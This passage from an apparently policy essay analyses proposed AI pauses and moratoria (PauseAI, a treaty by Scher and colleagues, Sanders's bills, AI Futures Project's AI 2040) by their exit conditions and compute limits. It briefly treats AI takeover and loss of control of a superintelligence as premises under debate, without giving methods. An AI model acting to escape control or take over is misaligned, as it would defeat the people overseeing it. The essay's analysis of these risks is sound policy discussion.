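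The second premise is easier to accept if the department opens quickly, but it might not. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau didn't issue its main mortgage rules until January 2013, two and a half years later. Algorithms would improve about 16-fold in that time at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite. If that research continued during the pause, a company could by then stay just under the limit and train a model that would have taken about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

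It would be fairly easy to tell whether the department was staffed and had rules, but a president could manipulate both without showing that any risk had changed. A president who wanted the pause to last could leave posts empty, and one who opposed it could fill them within weeks and approve weak rules.

Fear of a war over AI is a reason to join a mutual halt rather than to stop alone, so it gives the pause little support. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them.

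Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. One, an OpenAI researcher, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Less than two months later, the group joined the California lawsuit seeking a halt.

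PauseAI (2024), the campaign group's written proposal, sets a much stricter condition for resuming training. It would forbid general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) unless developers can guarantee their safety. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters (weights), takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

The last of these tests is now by far the strictest. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2022. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since, a developer could match GPT-4 today with about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, one fortieth of the proposal's compute limit.

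Under PauseAI's proposal, training could resume once people know how to build stronger systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be impossible, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems, which would make the pause permanent. If AI always obeys, the pause can't become permanent for this reason, and "safety" would mainly mean protection from misuse. The proposal has a separate rule for misuse, which would block the release of models with dangerous capabilities.

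The condition of democratic control doesn't depend on takeover. PauseAI argues that a superintelligence is too powerful for a single company or country to control, which is a worry only if somebody can control it. Anyone who fears a coup, or who thinks the public should decide, has reason to insist on this condition even after researchers have solved alignment. But the proposal doesn't define democratic control. All UN member states would have to sign the treaty, so an agency that judged whether a project met the condition would answer partly to the many member governments that aren't democratic.

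Concern about power also doesn't justify setting the limit at GPT-4's level. That model couldn't replace an army or a civil service, and companies have been selling much better models for years. A limit far below the point of danger makes sense when a mistake could mean extinction. Someone who fears a coup would have to explain why nobody should train a new model that only matches those already on sale.

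### Decades of limits on research

Scher and colleagues invite support from people who don't fear misaligned AI. But they also think humanity can probably survive the other dangers, which makes it hard to justify the whole treaty to those people.

The treaty would forbid research that makes general AI more capable, and medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods. Self-driving cars and other specialized systems would be exempt. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think a long halt can't work without them.

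Suppose it takes 100,000 chips to train a dangerous model today, and better algorithms cut that number by a factor of three each year. After two years it would take about 11,000 chips, still enough to fill a data center that inspectors could find. After five years it would take about 400, and after ten years about two. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

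A ten-year halt therefore needs limits on research, while a halt of two or three years might work without them. How long a halt can last without such limits depends on how fast research progresses. If the number of chips needed fell by a factor of ten each year, which is within the range Peter Barnett cites, it would drop from 100,000 to 1,000 in two years, and even a short halt would be much harder to enforce.

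Whether the research limits are proportionate depends mostly on how long the halt has to last. Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for decades because nobody knows how difficult alignment will be. They say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Once sudden takeover is rejected, this reason for a very long halt disappears. They list other problems for governments to address during a halt, including misuse, unemployment and concentrated power, but say only that leaders would probably want "at least years" to deal with them.

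The prospect of mass unemployment supports a moratorium, but hardly decades of restrictions on what scientists may study. Such restrictions are a major drawback in themselves, and they would also delay discoveries that nobody can foresee. Extinction would outweigh these drawbacks, but mass unemployment wouldn't, especially since governments could set up income support during a much shorter halt.

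The risk of a permanent worldwide dictatorship is the best remaining argument for the full treaty, because such a regime might be about as hard to reverse as an AI takeover. But people who fear one also have the most reason to distrust the treaty's surveillance.

The second deletion also changes when the treaty should end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when several conditions hold:

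- alignment researchers have succeeded at related problems for years
- experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence
- controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous AI are strong
- a globally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously

The first two have little purpose if AI always obeys. Governments could meet the third without any progress in alignment, for example by requiring DNA screening and protecting model weights from theft. The fourth would still matter to anyone who worries about one company or country getting too far ahead.

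The case for the low training cap is also somewhat weaker, because Scher and colleagues set it low out of fear that too high a limit would be disastrous. If the worst likely result is a catastrophe that humanity survives, it becomes more reasonable to accept some risk in return for better medical models.

### Extinction warnings in a bill about jobs and electricity

Sanders introduced his data center bill on March 25, 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026, official text). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it with him. They said its moratorium would buy time for strong federal rules on AI (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

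The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". But six of the ten entries in the first list of warnings are about jobs, such as Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. Another entry is the billionaire Larry Ellison's prediction that constant recording will keep citizens "on their best behavior".

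The exit conditions are even further from the takeover argument. Construction and upgrades could resume only after Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them
- workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth
- new data centers don't raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
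- affected communities can approve or reject new data centers
- new data centers receive no government subsidies and create union jobs

One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

None of the bill's conditions requires progress in keeping AI under control. The product review comes closest, since reviewers would have to make sure that a product doesn't threaten "the future of humanity". But they would review it only before release, and a company could lose control of a superintelligence long before it had a product to submit. The bill would also let companies keep training in the data centers they already own. These gaps make it too weak for someone who fears takeover. Someone who doesn't could keep every operative clause and remove only a few quotations.

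That makes takeover a held premise, but it doesn't show that the other reasons justify the moratorium. As with the local moratoria, complaints about bills and noise mostly justify conditions on construction. Job loss is a better reason, because a freeze on construction would eventually limit how many workers existing models could replace, which a cap on training wouldn't do.

The bill also tries to stop developers from avoiding the moratorium by building abroad. It would forbid exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, which now means almost every country. The ban would make it much harder to move projects to places like Abu Dhabi, though its effect would depend partly on how far the United States could control chips made in Taiwan.

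Congress might never meet some of the exit conditions if it took them literally. No policy can prevent all job displacement, and any data center that runs on gas adds to climate change. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, so their real function is the political one of committing supporters to a list of demands. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon have found common cause against data centers, and allies with such different politics may not agree on which demands to drop.

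Both of Sanders's bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

### A delay in which most people stop working

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July, presents its plan as a story rather than a bill, and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the companies improve their models slowly. The countries also enter a standoff in which they threaten to destroy one another's computing power.

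AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives two main reasons for the delay. First, the project doesn't expect people to keep control of superintelligent AI if the race continues. Second, if companies do make AI obedient, a tiny group of people, or even one person, could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months.

The second reason still holds after both deletions, and the plan addresses it directly. When dozens of companies are about equally advanced and everyone can see their research, none of them can easily gain a monopoly. This argument depends on rapid progress, which makes a short lead so valuable, but not on an AI that disobeys.

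The openness that protects against a monopoly could make misuse easier. Published research would help a hostile group train its own model, and safeguards would have to work at dozens of companies instead of a few.

The plan also wouldn't protect jobs, because it delays superintelligence while companies keep improving less capable AI. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, compared with about 60% of adults today. If Drago and Laine are right that governments look after people whose labor they need, most Americans would have lost that protection years before anyone built a superintelligence. A halt meant to preserve workers' bargaining power would have to stop AI at a much lower level of ability.

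### The proposals without AI takeover

All of these proposals keep their main justification even if a takeover would be slow. The table shows what happens under the second deletion, which assumes AI never takes over.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it | Best remaining reason | Hardest part to justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PauseAI** | Training above GPT-4's level | Safety and democratic control | Concentrated power and lack of consent | A limit as low as GPT-4 |
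| **ControlAI's UK bill** | Superintelligence and automated AI research | Repeal | Coups | Life sentences for automated research |
| **Scher and colleagues** | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research toward superintelligence | Progress in alignment, controls on misuse and a monitored global project | Misuse and concentrated power | Decades of limits on research |
| **Sanders and Casar: ban** | Superintelligence | Repeal | Loss of work and influence | No exit even if the public consents |
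| **Sanders and Casar: pause** | Developing systems that take 10^25 FLOP or more to train | A staffed regulator with clear rules | Misuse | A long wait for the regulator |
| **Data center bill** | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Laws on product review, jobs, bills and local approval, plus an express vote | Job loss | Stopping construction over costs that conditions could address |
| **AI Futures Project** | Superintelligence before 2040 | The scenario's date of 2040 | Concentrated power | Publishing research that could help people misuse AI |
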